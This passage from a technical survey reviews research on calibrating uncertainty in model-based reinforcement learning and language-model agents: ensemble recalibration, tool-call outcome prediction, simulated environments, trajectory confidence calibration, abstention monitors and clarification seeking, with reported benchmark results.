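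In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) therefore keep simulations short and start each one from a state the agent has actually been in. Their first mathematical analysis suggested that real data were always preferable to simulated data. Simulation became worthwhile in theory only when they added a measurement of how well the model predicted beyond its training data. In practice, their agent needed less real experience than earlier model-based agents and eventually performed as well as the best agents without a model.

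*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) builds on this design, which stores real and simulated steps separately. The real steps are used to train the model, so they determine where it is accurate, and they also provide the starting points for simulations. The longer a simulation runs, the more its steps can differ from the real ones. The 2024 method estimates where the model is reliable and adapts the simulations to that estimate.

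Comparing the predictions of several models, as in the plant-watering experiment, is one way to make such an estimate. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, worked with an agent called PE-DS, which has an *ensemble* of neural networks that each predict a range of next states. The agent merges them into a single bell curve, whose variance has two parts:

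total variance = average variance within each network's prediction + variance between the networks' central predictions

Suppose three networks predict a robot's next position, each with a standard deviation of 1. If all three predictions centre on 12, the merged prediction also has a standard deviation of 1. If they centre on 10, 12 and 14, the merged standard deviation rises to about 1.9. The variance within each prediction reflects randomness that the networks predict in the environment, while the variance added by their disagreement reflects the agent's ignorance.

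Networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake, and their predictions may differ by too much or too little. The spread between predictions can still indicate which ones deserve more doubt, even if it doesn't give the right probability for any of them.

### Recalibrating the environment model

Malik and colleagues tested whether correcting those probabilities improves an agent's decisions. They took existing agents and added one stage to their training:

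1. The agent acts in the environment and adds the results to its data.
2. It splits the data into a training set and a calibration set, and trains its environment model on the first.
3. For each real outcome in the calibration set, it records the probability that the model had given to a result that low or lower.
4. It fits a function R that converts each of these probabilities into the share of outcomes that actually fell at or below that point.
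5. It applies R to all the model's predictions and plans with the corrected ones.

Suppose the model's 90% intervals contain the next state only 70% of the time, with 15% of real outcomes falling below the interval and 15% above. Each interval runs from the model's 5% point to its 95% point. R then maps 0.05 to 0.15 and 0.95 to 0.85, so the old interval counts as a 70% interval, and a true 90% interval has to be wider. If the model predicts sales of 100 with a standard deviation of 10, its original 90% interval is 84 to 116. If real sales also follow a bell curve around 100, the corrected interval is 74 to 126.

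The same R applies to every prediction, so it corrects the model's average overconfidence, but the intervals can still be too narrow in unfamiliar situations and too wide in familiar ones. Malik and colleagues warn that when a model makes different kinds of forecasts, recalibration can produce intervals that are correct on average but too vague.

Malik and colleagues also prove that a model gives the right average value for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) if it is calibrated over the states that the policy visits. But an agent's calibration data come from its past behaviour, and planning searches for better behaviour that may lead to other states. Calibration alone is also not enough, as Malik and colleagues accept. A model that always predicted each state's long-run frequency would give the right average but, like a forecaster who always states the average success rate, wouldn't help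 the agent choose between actions.

### What recalibration gained

The experiments compare the same agent with and without recalibration. The first used a bandit in which the player sees some information before each choice. The agent assumes that rewards depend on this information in a straight-line fashion, and picks the option with the highest plausible reward. On two artificial datasets where the assumption was true, recalibration made no difference. On four real datasets, where it might be false, the total rewards over 2,000 choices were:

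| Dataset | Without recalibration | With recalibration | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1,429 | 1,676 | 3,122 |
| Covertype | 558 | 678 | 1,200 |
| Adult | 131 | 199 | 1,200 |
| Census | 208 | 604 | 1,200 |

The margins of error overlap for Mushroom but not for the other three. Even with recalibration, the agent earned at most slightly more than half of the possible reward, because recalibration corrects a model's confidence but doesn't fix a model that is too simple.

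In the second test, an agent ordered perishable goods using sales records from a supermarket chain in Ecuador. Each day, a neural network predicted demand for the next five days. The agent simulated 5,000 random sequences of orders and placed the first order from the best one. Its loss was the number of units that spoiled plus the number that customers wanted but the shop didn't have. The comparison also included a fixed rule that stocked 1.5 times the expected demand.

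| | Recalibrated | Not recalibrated | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoiled units | 7,466 | 3,148 | 13,699 |
| Unmet demand | 9,327 | 17,358 | 11,817 |
| Total loss | 16,793 | 20,506 | 25,516 |

The paper's text reports a 14% improvement, but these figures imply 18%. Recalibration more than doubled the waste but nearly halved the shortages, which lowered the total loss because the loss counted both equally. A shop that cared mainly about waste would have done better with the original model, unless it also changed the agent's goal.

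In the third test, Malik and colleagues applied recalibration to PE-DS in three simulated control tasks. The recalibrated agent did at least as well as the original in all three. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, it came close to the best known performance after about 180,000 steps, and they report that it needed 50% fewer samples than the leading earlier method. The published curves plot the highest reward reached so far, which means they would not show any later decline. In a pole-balancing task, recalibration made the early prediction intervals both narrower and more accurate, so the original model's intervals had been too wide there.

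These results are good evidence that better-calibrated predictions can improve decisions, at least in these tasks. But Malik and colleagues point out that an agent with wrong probabilities will still choose well if its model ranks the actions in the right order.

### Predicting the result of a tool call

A language model can both write a tool call and predict its result. In *World Modelling Improves Language Model Agents*, Guo, Domingues and colleagues (2025) trained a model with about 8 billion parameters to do both, using a method they call DyMo. The first stage of training used examples of correct calls, together with logs that paired calls with their results, including failures. The second stage used reinforcement learning. The model wrote two calls for each request, the environment ran both, and the model learned from their scores and from predicting the messages that came back.

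After training, the model can use its predictions before anything runs:

1. It writes several candidate calls for the same request.
2. For each candidate, it predicts the environment's response and gives a probability that the call will succeed.
3. It outputs the candidate with the highest probability. In a second version, it refuses if no candidate scores above 0.92.

Simulating payments first lets the agent avoid making several real ones to see which works. The agent uses the prediction only to choose the call, so it doesn't need to keep the prediction as a substitute for the result.

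DyMo was tested on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of single requests. The "state" after a call is the pass or error message from the benchmark's checker, so DyMo learned to predict whether the checker would accept a call. In the directory example, this would be closer to judging whether `mkdir archive` is the right command than to predicting what will be on the disk afterwards.

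After the first stage, 93.6% of the model's pass-or-error predictions were correct, compared with 71% for always guessing the more common answer. When none of its tools suited the request, the model correctly used no tool in 76.3% of cases, compared with 58.1% without training on predictions. Most of this advantage disappeared after reinforcement learning, which raised the rate to about 90% with or without DyMo. Overall accuracy was still higher with DyMo in both stages (86.7%) than without it (80.2%).

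Choosing each call from two candidates made the model more consistent. The share of requests it handled correctly in all 32 attempts rose from 67.1% to 78.1%.

When the model could refuse, about 94.5% of the calls it made were correct. It refused 23.8% of requests with one candidate and 13.3% with 64. With 64 candidates, 100 requests led to about 82 correct calls, five wrong ones and 13 refusals. A model that had to answer got about 88 right and 12 wrong, so refusing prevented roughly seven errors but also lost roughly six correct calls.

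Guo and colleagues also report that the final model's true negative rate was below 50%. If they use the usual definition, the model predicted success for more than half of the calls that failed, which would fit their observation that failures became rare during training. But they say the model rejected too many correct calls, which is the opposite error. It is therefore unclear which way the predictions were biased.

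### Training in a simulated environment

Developers can also train one language model in an environment simulated by another. Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, gave a model a description of the tools, an example of a completed task and the conversation so far, and had it write what each tool would return. In one example, an agent requests a customer's details. The simulator has no such record, so it invents a plausible address, date of birth and credit card. The agent receives these details where a real tool output would appear, and in the same format, so a label based on the message's type would mark them as observed.

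Simulated training nevertheless improved performance on real tasks. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to do office work, then continued with reinforcement learning in either the real test environment or a simulation by o4-mini, which also decided whether each attempt had succeeded. They tested the results in the real environment:

| Training | Tasks with two applications | Tasks with three applications |
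|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Reinforcement learning in the real environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Reinforcement learning in the simulation | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Judging by the percentages, each group probably had just over 50 tasks, so the simulation's lead over the real environment may be two or three tasks per group. Any real advantage might come from more instructive feedback rather than greater accuracy. The real environment returned short, fixed error messages, while the simulator explained problems, such as a meeting that overlapped with a lunch break.

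Li and colleagues also compared training on equal amounts of recorded and simulated experience. The simulated experience worked about as well on two groups of benchmarks and better on a third, and adding more of it improved results further. They caution that simulated environments may differ systematically from real ones. Their tests measured task completion, not whether training on invented tool outputs makes an agent more likely to invent results itself.

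### Success that disappears in the real environment

An agent's success inside a simulation is weak evidence that the simulation is accurate. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, had an agent play two text games that a language model simulated, then repeated its actions in the real games. One simulator was a language model given a description of the game and the history so far, and the other was their own system, *Trace2Env*.

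| Game and simulator | Success in the simulation | Success when replayed |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, prompted model | 97% | 3% |
| ALFWorld, Trace2Env | 88% | 85% |
| SciWorld, prompted model | 92.5% | 45% |
| SciWorld, Trace2Env | 87.5% | 60% |

An agent that played the real games from the start succeeded in 93% of ALFWorld tasks and 85% of SciWorld tasks. The less accurate simulator gave the higher apparent success rate in both games.

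In one ALFWorld task, for example, the agent had to place two tissue boxes on a coffee table and used the command "put", which the game doesn't support. The prompted model responded that the first box was on the table and continued the simulation as if it were. The agent then fetched the second box, placed it the same way and received a success message. In the replay, the real game responded "Nothing happens." to the command, and the agent was still holding the first box. A simulator that accepts "put" could make the replay fail on every task that involves placing an object, which may be why the replay score was so low.

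Trace2Env correctly returned "Nothing happens." The agent checked what it was carrying, asked for help, found the valid command "move" and finished the task.

### A simulator that notes what it invented

Trace2Env is meant for systems that are no longer accessible but whose logs remain. It first turns the logs into a reference containing the possible actions, the original observations, general rules and links from each rule to the runs that support it. It marks a rule as tentative or conflicted if the evidence is weak. During a simulation, it keeps the facts of the current run separate, so that a file from an old log doesn't appear in a new run.

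The system also tracks changes that produce no output. For example, if an agent deletes `report.txt` and gets a blank reply, a later attempt to read the file should fail. If the system has no stored facts about a file, it treats the file's existence as unknown instead of assuming the file is missing.

For each action, the simulating model looks up relevant evidence and submits a form with the following entries, among others:

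- the changes to the environment's state
- the outcome, which can be "unknown"
- the text that the environment would return
- the evidence it relied on
- its uncertainty, meaning anything it couldn't establish from the evidence

Sometimes the real system would show content that the model has no access to, such as the text of an existing file. The instructions require the model to write plausible content and record this under uncertainty. A program then checks the proposed changes against the known rules and the current state.

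With GPT-5.6 Sol as the simulator, Trace2Env raised the average quality of single predictions across seven environments from 69.5 to 75.9 out of 100. Another language model scored the predictions by comparing them with the real outputs. For terminal commands, the factual accuracy score reached only 50.5, up from 41.7. On these commands, adding original observations to a basic version raised the overall score by about 2.5 points, while adding only general rules and notes brought no improvement.

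These tests score the simulated outputs but not the accuracy of the uncertainty notes. In the published procedure, the agent doesn't see the notes. It receives only the text of the output, which the simulator also stores in its memory beside the action. The simulator must keep later outputs consistent with this memory, so if it invents a file, it must treat that file as real for the rest of the run. The agent that reads the file has no sign that it was invented.

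## Measuring and training confidence over many steps

An agent can state its confidence in its latest step or in the whole task, even if its record mixes real outputs with its own guesses. Developers have to measure the two separately, because an agent's confidence in the whole task can be badly wrong when its confidence in each step is perfectly calibrated.

### From single steps to the whole task

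A task of twenty steps, like a simulation of the same length, succeeds only 36% of the time if each step is right 95% of the time and one error spoils the result. That figure assumes independent errors. An agent that states 95% at each step is calibrated in all three of these cases:

| How the errors fall | Chance that all twenty steps succeed |
|---|---|
| Independently of one another | 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% |
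| Always together, in the same runs | 95% |
| Never two in the same run | 0% |

Each step fails in 5% of runs. If no two failures occur in the same run, twenty steps produce a failure in every run, so the last row is zero.

For two steps, Lin and colleagues give the exact relationship. If the steps succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes, then:

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

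Multiplying the two probabilities is correct only when ρ is zero. With more than two steps, even knowing all the pairwise correlations isn't enough to determine the joint probability.

The directory example shows how errors cluster. Suppose `mkdir archive` works 90% of the time, and the three move commands put their files in the directory whenever it exists. Each of the four steps then succeeds 90% of the time. Multiplying these figures gives 66%, but the task succeeds 90% of the time, because all three moves fail in the same runs as `mkdir`. The product would be right if each factor were the chance that a step succeeds *given that all the earlier steps did*, which makes the factors here 0.9, 1, 1 and 1.

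Lin and colleagues measured this clustering in ALFWorld. They counted a step as correct if it did not lengthen the remaining plan of the game's built-in expert. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance of no wrong step, but 62% of runs had none. Over the full 50 steps, the figures were 14% and 27%.

Multiplying an agent's *stated* confidences also compounds any overconfidence in them. In a separate test with chains of four questions, the calibration error was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence shifted the result about ten times as far as the correlation did.

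All of this assumes that a wrong step ruins the task. Many agents can retry a failed command, so a more direct approach is to ask for the probability that the whole task will succeed.

### How overconfident agents are

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked three models for that probability on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software repairs. One copy of the model wrote the repair (the *patch*), and another copy estimated its chance of success. The second copy could read files and search the code but could not run anything, so it never saw a test result. It gave its estimate at one of three stages:

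- **Before the work,** from the task description and the code.
- **During the work,** from the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the other copy's steps.
- **After the work,** from the finished patch.

| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate 25% of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Average estimate 50% of the way through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
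| Average estimate 75% of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |

Gemini completed 22% of the tasks and predicted 77% after reviewing its patches. Before the work began, its average estimate was 99%.

Estimates fell during the work about as much in runs that went on to succeed as in runs that failed, so the decline is weak evidence of growing awareness of trouble. Average confidence in successful and failed runs stayed within five percentage points of each other throughout. By the 75% mark, Claude's estimate was below its true success rate, and its AUROC was 0.52, barely better than guessing.

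Kaddour and colleagues also tried telling the model to look for bugs in the final review before estimating the chance that the patch was correct. In one task, the patch added a missing identifier to a list of fields that a library website retrieves. The ordinary reviewer, which was asked only whether the patch was correct, judged that this small change fitted the existing code and gave it an 85% chance. The reviewer looking for bugs followed the data further and found that a later function still left the field out of the response. It gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed.

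The new instruction lowered the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also roughly doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52. The effect on ranking differed between models:

| AUROC of the estimate | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| After the work, ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
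| After the work, looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Looking for bugs lowered GPT's estimates by 11 points on good patches and 12 on bad ones, so the estimates didn't separate the two any better. Rescaling the ordinary reviews' scores with a fitted formula gave a calibration error of only 0.01. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more on bad patches than on good ones, as a developer would want, but with 100 tasks neither difference was statistically significant.

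In the first two rows, all three models ranked tasks slightly better before the work than after an ordinary review, even though they had less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is, but these differences are also within the margin of error.

Asking three models did not help much either. In 87% of cases, all three agreed before the task began on whether it would succeed, but they were right in only 13% of those cases.

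### Stated confidence and token probabilities

Asking a model for its confidence takes one extra line of output and works with any model. An alternative is to use the model's probabilities for each token it generates, but many providers don't make these available. Token probabilities measure how certain the model is of its wording, so an agent that could equally well list a folder or check an exit status may give each command a low probability even though both are good choices.

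Developers can also sample several answers and measure how much the answers agree. This takes a lot of compute over a long run, and it may be impossible to repeat the run fairly. For example, if the agent deletes a file in one attempt, the next attempt starts in a changed environment.

Oh and colleagues tested stated confidence and two measures based on token probabilities on τ²-bench, where an agent handles customer-service requests from a simulated user. They averaged each measure over the whole run and used the average to predict whether the run succeeded. The AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.69 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.47 to 0.66 for Kimi K2.5. The best result, 0.69, came from GPT-4.1's stated confidence on telecom problems, but the same measure scored only 0.58 on retail problems.

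Averaging also hid how uncertainty changed within runs. On the telecom problems, the agents' uncertainty, measured from token probabilities, fell more steeply towards the end of failed runs than towards the end of successful ones.

### Checking confidence along the way

A single score for the whole run doesn't show whether an agent's confidence was wrong early or late. Lin and colleagues therefore asked agents at every step for the probability that the task would succeed, and compared each answer with the final outcome. To calculate their *trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error*, they put the answers from all steps into bins, as is done with separate claims for the ordinary calibration error.

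They also built a baseline that predicts success from the step number alone, and fitted it to the outcomes of other runs. It could not use the total length of the run, which is unknown until the run ends.

The tests covered four models. Two answered HotpotQA questions in up to six steps, and two played ALFWorld for up to 50. In the table, a positive gap means that stated confidence was higher than the true success rate, in percentage points:

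| Model and task | Calibration error | Early gap | Late gap | Ranked runs better than the step number did? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.125 | −10 | +29 | Slightly, but not reliably |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 0.248 | +25 | +61 | Yes |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.209 | −12 | +42 | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ALFWorld | 0.650 | +30 | +83 | No |

Gemini's late gap is based on only 13 answers, but all four models were overconfident late in their runs, and more so than at the start.

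The pooled calibration error hides this drift because errors in opposite directions partly cancel when answers from different steps fall into the same bin. Qwen2.5-32B's confidence was 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. Lin and colleagues then corrected the model's confidence with a curve fitted to all the steps together, which lowered the pooled error to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged.

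In ALFWorld, the step number helps predict success because successful runs tend to finish early, so most runs still going at step 45 are failing. An agent that keeps stating the same probability will therefore become overconfident as the run continues. On HotpotQA, Gemini usually finished in two or three steps, so the step number had almost no predictive value and stated confidence ranked runs better. Stated confidence was still much worse calibrated than the simple formula.

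Agents are not always overconfident late in a task. In Kaddour and colleagues' coding tasks, confidence estimates fell as the work went on. But in that study, a separate copy of the model monitored the work, and every run contributed an estimate at each stage.

Llama's stated confidence was usually higher in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded (AUROC 0.29). Recalibration reduced its calibration error to almost zero, but did so by giving nearly every answer the same confidence, about 11%, which can't distinguish runs that will fail from runs that will succeed.

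The ALFWorld agents also stated their confidence in each action. On average, this confidence was too low throughout the run, while their forecasts for the whole task ended up too high, so checking one would not have revealed the error in the other. When the agents made their first mistake, their confidence in that action averaged about 85%. The mistake came roughly a third of the way through the run for Qwen and a fifth for Llama. In about six out of ten of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been, but only 10% of Qwen's and 8% of Llama's succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute the low success rate to the steps used to undo the mistake.

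### Holistic Trajectory Calibration

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, use token probabilities without averaging them into a single number. Their method, *Holistic Trajectory Calibration*, looks at how the probabilities change over a finished run:

1. The harness saves the logarithm of the probability of every token that the agent generated.
2. A program converts these values into 48 features. They describe how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, how confident the agent was at the start and the end, and how long the run and its steps were.
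3. A logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability of success.

Writing **x** for the features, **w** for the weights and b for a constant, step 3 is:

confidence = σ(**w** · **x** + b)

where σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The researchers fit the weights to past runs labelled as successes or failures. One version keeps all 48 features but discourages large weights. A reduced version pushes many weights to exactly zero, so it relies on fewer features.

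They chose a simple model because labelled runs are scarce. With 100 to 400 runs on a set of factual questions, it made smaller and more consistent errors than the neural networks they tried.

The table compares the reduced version with stated confidence and with the average token probability in the last step. The researchers rescaled the latter by *temperature scaling*, which makes all scores more or less extreme by one fitted factor. Each cell gives the calibration error, then the AUROC:

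| Benchmark | Stated confidence | Last-step probability, rescaled | Holistic Trajectory Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 0.121, 0.655 | 0.071, 0.698 | 0.068, 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.454, 0.593 | 0.139, 0.610 | 0.102, 0.706 |
| HLE (very hard expert questions) | 0.656, 0.614 | 0.436, 0.628 | 0.031, 0.644 |

The rescaled column is the fairer comparison, because stated confidence was not fitted to labelled runs before rescaling. On the first two benchmarks, the method improved on the rescaled scores mainly by better separating good runs from bad ones. On HLE, the calibration error fell sharply but the ranking barely improved, so the method mostly learned how low to set its scores.

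A language model graded the answers, and its grades matched those of human experts in 90–95% of the cases the experts checked. Most of the benchmarks were sets of questions, where a run does little lasting damage. The method also needs token probabilities, and it scores runs only after they finish, so it cannot provide a warning partway through.

The saved probabilities cover only what the agent wrote, so a tool's output affects the score only through the agent's words. If the agent invents a temperature as fluently as it would copy a real one, the features may look the same in both cases.

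### Training confidence against the outcome

Another approach is to train the agent to state better figures in the first place. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, points out that earlier training methods mostly rewarded confidence for matching the correctness of the current answer or step. In a long task, several actions may be equally good, and a sensible step can still belong to a failing attempt. Hathidara's method scores every step against the final result:

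1. The agent attempts the same task six times. At each step, it writes an action and a number from 0 to 100 for the chance that this attempt will succeed.
2. When an attempt ends, all its steps receive its outcome as their label, 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. Each step earns a reward based on the Brier score. If c is the stated confidence and Y the outcome, the reward is 1 − (c − Y)².
4. The training makes a step's output more likely if its attempt did better than the average of the six, or if its reward was higher than their average.

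The reward in step 3 is a *proper scoring rule*, which means an agent earns the most on average by stating the true probability. If an attempt has a 30% chance of success, stating 30% earns 0.79 on average and stating 90% earns 0.43.

Hathidara's full reward adds a small bonus for writing the number in the right format and another to stop the agent from always answering 0 or 100. In one version, the second bonus is largest at 50%, so the full reward is no longer a proper scoring rule. With the weights used, an agent with a 5% chance of success maximizes its expected reward by stating about 18%. Another version rewards confidence that differs from the task's average.

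The main test used Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld:

| Training | Tasks completed | Calibration error, all steps | AUROC, first three steps | Success rate of the most confident 10% of those steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1% | 0.419 | 0.689 | 49.3% |
| Format bonus only | 18.8% | 0.429 | 0.708 | 46.5% |
| Brier reward, bonus for being near 50% | 19.4% | 0.115 | 0.761 | 56.1% |
| Brier reward, bonus for varied confidence | 18.9% | 0.054 | 0.790 | 63.5% |

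Two other versions gave results in the same range. Training with a Brier reward therefore made the agent's confidence more accurate without noticeably changing how well it did the tasks.

The fall in calibration error is less impressive than it looks. Failed attempts last longer, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. Training lowered the agent's average confidence from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%, but an agent that always answered 5.7% would have had almost no calibration error. The improvement in AUROC is better evidence that the agent learned something about individual cases.

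It mostly learned which tasks it tends to fail. To test whether it could also tell a good attempt from a bad one, Hathidara compared attempts at the same task. In that comparison, the AUROC over the first three steps was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, and no version met the criterion Hathidara had set in advance. An agent trained this way on file-moving tasks might learn that such tasks often go wrong without learning to notice that a particular `mkdir` failed.

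The results in TextWorld, a similar text game, were more encouraging. The same-task AUROC rose by 0.07 over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared when measured over whole attempts. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the trained agents succeeded too rarely for a useful comparison.

Hathidara also trained the model on recorded attempts, without letting it act. The AUROC of its confidence rose from 0.52 to 0.68 in ALFWorld, from 0.58 to 0.72 in TextWorld and from 0.46 to 0.85 in WebShop. A formula that used only the step number and output length did better than the trained confidence in ALFWorld (0.79) and TextWorld (0.86), but not in WebShop. After Hathidara adjusted for step number and output length, the trained model's confidence still predicted success in all three environments, while the untrained model's confidence was close to chance.

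This training also changed the model's token probabilities. Before training, they predicted success better than stated confidence did in all three environments. Afterwards, the model was far more certain of its wording in all three, and in TextWorld and WebShop it was more certain on the steps of failed attempts than on those of successful ones. A developer who trains an agent to state its confidence may therefore have to stop relying on its token probabilities.

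### Moving to a new agent

All the fitted methods learn from past runs, so their scores may be wrong for an agent that behaves differently. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) tested this for a separate program that monitors an agent's actions and the feedback the agent receives. One part of the program estimates the probability of success and another that of failure. When either estimate reaches 95%, the program stops the run to save money.

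Cao used 4,989 recorded runs by ten agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. For each agent, he trained the program on the other nine agents' runs and tested it on that agent's runs. The program's predictions of success had an average confidence of 97% and were right 95% of the time, while its predictions of failure had an average confidence of 96% and were right 85% of the time.

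Some combinations were much worse. For GPT-5 mini, the program's predictions of success were right only 78% of the time, 19 points below its confidence. For Claude Opus 4.6, the program's predictions of failure were overconfident by 11 points, though there were only 41 of them.

Part of the problem is that agents succeed at different rates, so Cao adjusted the scores using each new agent's true success rate. This left gaps of 14 points for GPT-5 mini and 11 for Claude Opus 4.6. He then trained the program on eight agents at a time and applied the same copy to the remaining two. The typical difference between the two agents' gaps was 2 points for predictions of success and 4 for predictions of failure, below the threshold he had set in advance for a widespread problem. The two large errors persisted whichever agents the program was trained on.

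They did not reappear on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench. There the program never predicted success for GPT-5 mini, and its error for Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet Cao's criterion for persistence. Calibration therefore carried over to most new agents in this one benchmark, but a developer would have had to check the agents to find the exceptions.

Zhang and colleagues report a more favourable result for Holistic Trajectory Calibration. They fitted a version to several sets of tasks and tested it on GAIA, a benchmark of open-ended assistant tasks that was not among them. It had the lowest calibration error of the methods they compared. This tested a change of task, whereas Cao tested a change of agent.

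### Confidence in the task or in a fact

Nearly all these scores estimate whether a task will succeed. If the agent in the directory example states 30%, it may doubt that `archive` exists, that the user wanted it there, or that it can finish in time. None of the methods in this section produces a probability for a fact such as "`archive` exists". Lin and colleagues came closest by collecting confidence in single actions, but an agent can be sure that `mkdir archive` is the right command and still not know whether it worked. A Bayes filter does give such a probability if it has a good model of the environment.

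Oh and colleagues come closest to separating an agent's own uncertainty from that of its observations. In their τ²-bench test, token probabilities covered only the action term of their entropy formula. To estimate the observation term, they had the agent's model compute how surprising the simulated user's messages were. These figures differed markedly from those of the model that wrote the messages, so an agent's model is a poor guide to how predictable its observations are. Oh and colleagues suggest using a separate model of the environment instead. Even an accurate estimate would measure how predictable a reply is, which can differ from how much it reveals. For example, if every `mkdir` returns blank output, that output is perfectly predictable but reveals nothing about the directory.

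## Whether checking, asking and abstaining reduce confident errors

A confidence score can prevent an error only if it changes what the agent does. An agent with low confidence can read the disk, ask the user or decline to answer. All three have drawbacks, and declining also removes answers that would have been correct, so a fall in errors is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks the agent still completes.

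### What a check is worth

Suppose a wrong step costs 100 and a completely reliable check costs 2. If p is the probability that the step is right, the agent should check whenever

(1 − p) × 100 > 2

which means whenever p is below 98%. An agent that is right 90% of the time should therefore always check, but it will do so only if it knows how often it is wrong:

| Agent (right 90% of the time) | Loss it expects without a check | What it does | Actual average cost |
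|---|---|---|---|
| Believes 90% | 10 | Checks | 2 |
| Believes 99% | 1 | Skips the check | 10 |

Overconfidence is harmless here unless it raises the agent's confidence above 98%. An agent that is 95% confident but right only 70% of the time still checks.

An agent also saves money if it can tell which of its steps are more likely to be wrong. Suppose half of its steps are right 99.5% of the time and the other half 80.5%, which averages 90%. An agent that can tell the two groups apart checks only the second, and its average cost per step falls from 2 to 1.25.

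The calculation assumes that the check comes in time to prevent the loss. Because it may not, Lin and colleagues argue that an agent should act on whether intervening now would change the outcome, rather than on the probability of failure. In the directory example, listing the folder before the first move command can save all three files. After the second move has overwritten `jan.txt`, failure is certain, but listing the folder will not recover that file.

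### Abstaining compared with chance

Declining to answer lowers the number of wrong answers even if the agent picks the questions at random. An agent that would get 56 of 100 questions wrong will give about 37 wrong answers if it declines a third of the questions at random, but it will also lose about 15 of its 44 correct answers. To be useful, a rule for abstaining has to prevent more errors than declining the same number of questions at random.

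Gurram made this comparison for a monitor that follows fixed rules and never consults a language model. The monitor withholds the agent's answer after a second failed tool call, or if the answer contains a number that doesn't appear in any tool output. It checked GPT-4o mini on 600 tasks, with string matching as the scoring method:

| | Wrong | Correct | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 55.8% | 44.2% | 0% |
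| Random abstention | 37.1% | 29.4% | 33.5% |
| Monitor | 32.8% | 33.7% | 33.5% |

The monitor lowered the share of wrong answers by 23 percentage points, but random abstention would have achieved 19 of them.

Only one of the monitor's two rules mostly blocked wrong answers. The monitor stopped 139 tasks because of failed calls, and the agent had got 85% of these wrong in the run without the monitor. It stopped 62 because of unsupported numbers, but the agent had got only 24% of those wrong, so this rule mostly blocked correct answers. One reason is that it treated list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported numbers.

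The result was worse under Gurram's stricter validator, which could score 475 of the tasks. The monitor declined 186 of these and caught 100 errors, while random abstention would have caught about 130. Correct answers fell from 144 to 41, compared with about 88 under random abstention. Part of the difference is noise, since two identical runs of GPT-4o mini disagree on about 15% of the scores, but the monitor showed no sign of abstaining more often on wrong answers. On three open-weight models, whose answers were scored by string matching, its abstentions were also no better than chance.

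Fixing the harness helped far more than the monitor did. The original prompt did not show the model which parameters each tool expected, so many calls failed. When Gurram added this information, GPT-4o mini's accuracy without a monitor rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. The failed-call rule then applied to only 2.7% of runs, and the monitor as a whole did worse than abstaining at random. The monitor takes about seven millionths of a second per run, so running time does not limit its use.

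### Asking the user

If the user did not say where `archive` should go, no listing of the disk will settle the question. To show an agent when to ask, Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, uses the prompt to separate doubt about the request from doubt about the action. At each step:

1. The model rates how incomplete the request is. A rating of 0 means that there is one correct interpretation, 0.5 means that the user probably has a preference they did not state, and 1 means that critical details are missing.
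2. It chooses an action and states its confidence that the action will make progress.
3. If the first rating is 0.5 or higher, it must ask for clarification instead.
4. The harness keeps both figures and the model's explanations in the history.

Matsnev tested this on versions of ALFWorld and the online shop WebShop in which half the requests, such as "put a mug somewhere", lacked a detail. An agent that asked about an incomplete request received the full version and continued. The two baselines stated a single confidence figure, and one also kept it in the history.

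The main measure, *F1*, is a score between 0 and 1 that combines the share of the agent's questions that concerned vague requests with the share of vague requests it asked about. The first three rows show averages over five models, including GPT-5.1. The last row shows the score of an agent that always asks, which is 0.67 when half the requests are vague.

| | F1, ALFWorld | F1, WebShop |
|---|---|---|
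| One confidence figure | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| One confidence figure, kept in the history | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Separate figures for request and action | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Asking every time | 0.67 | 0.67 |

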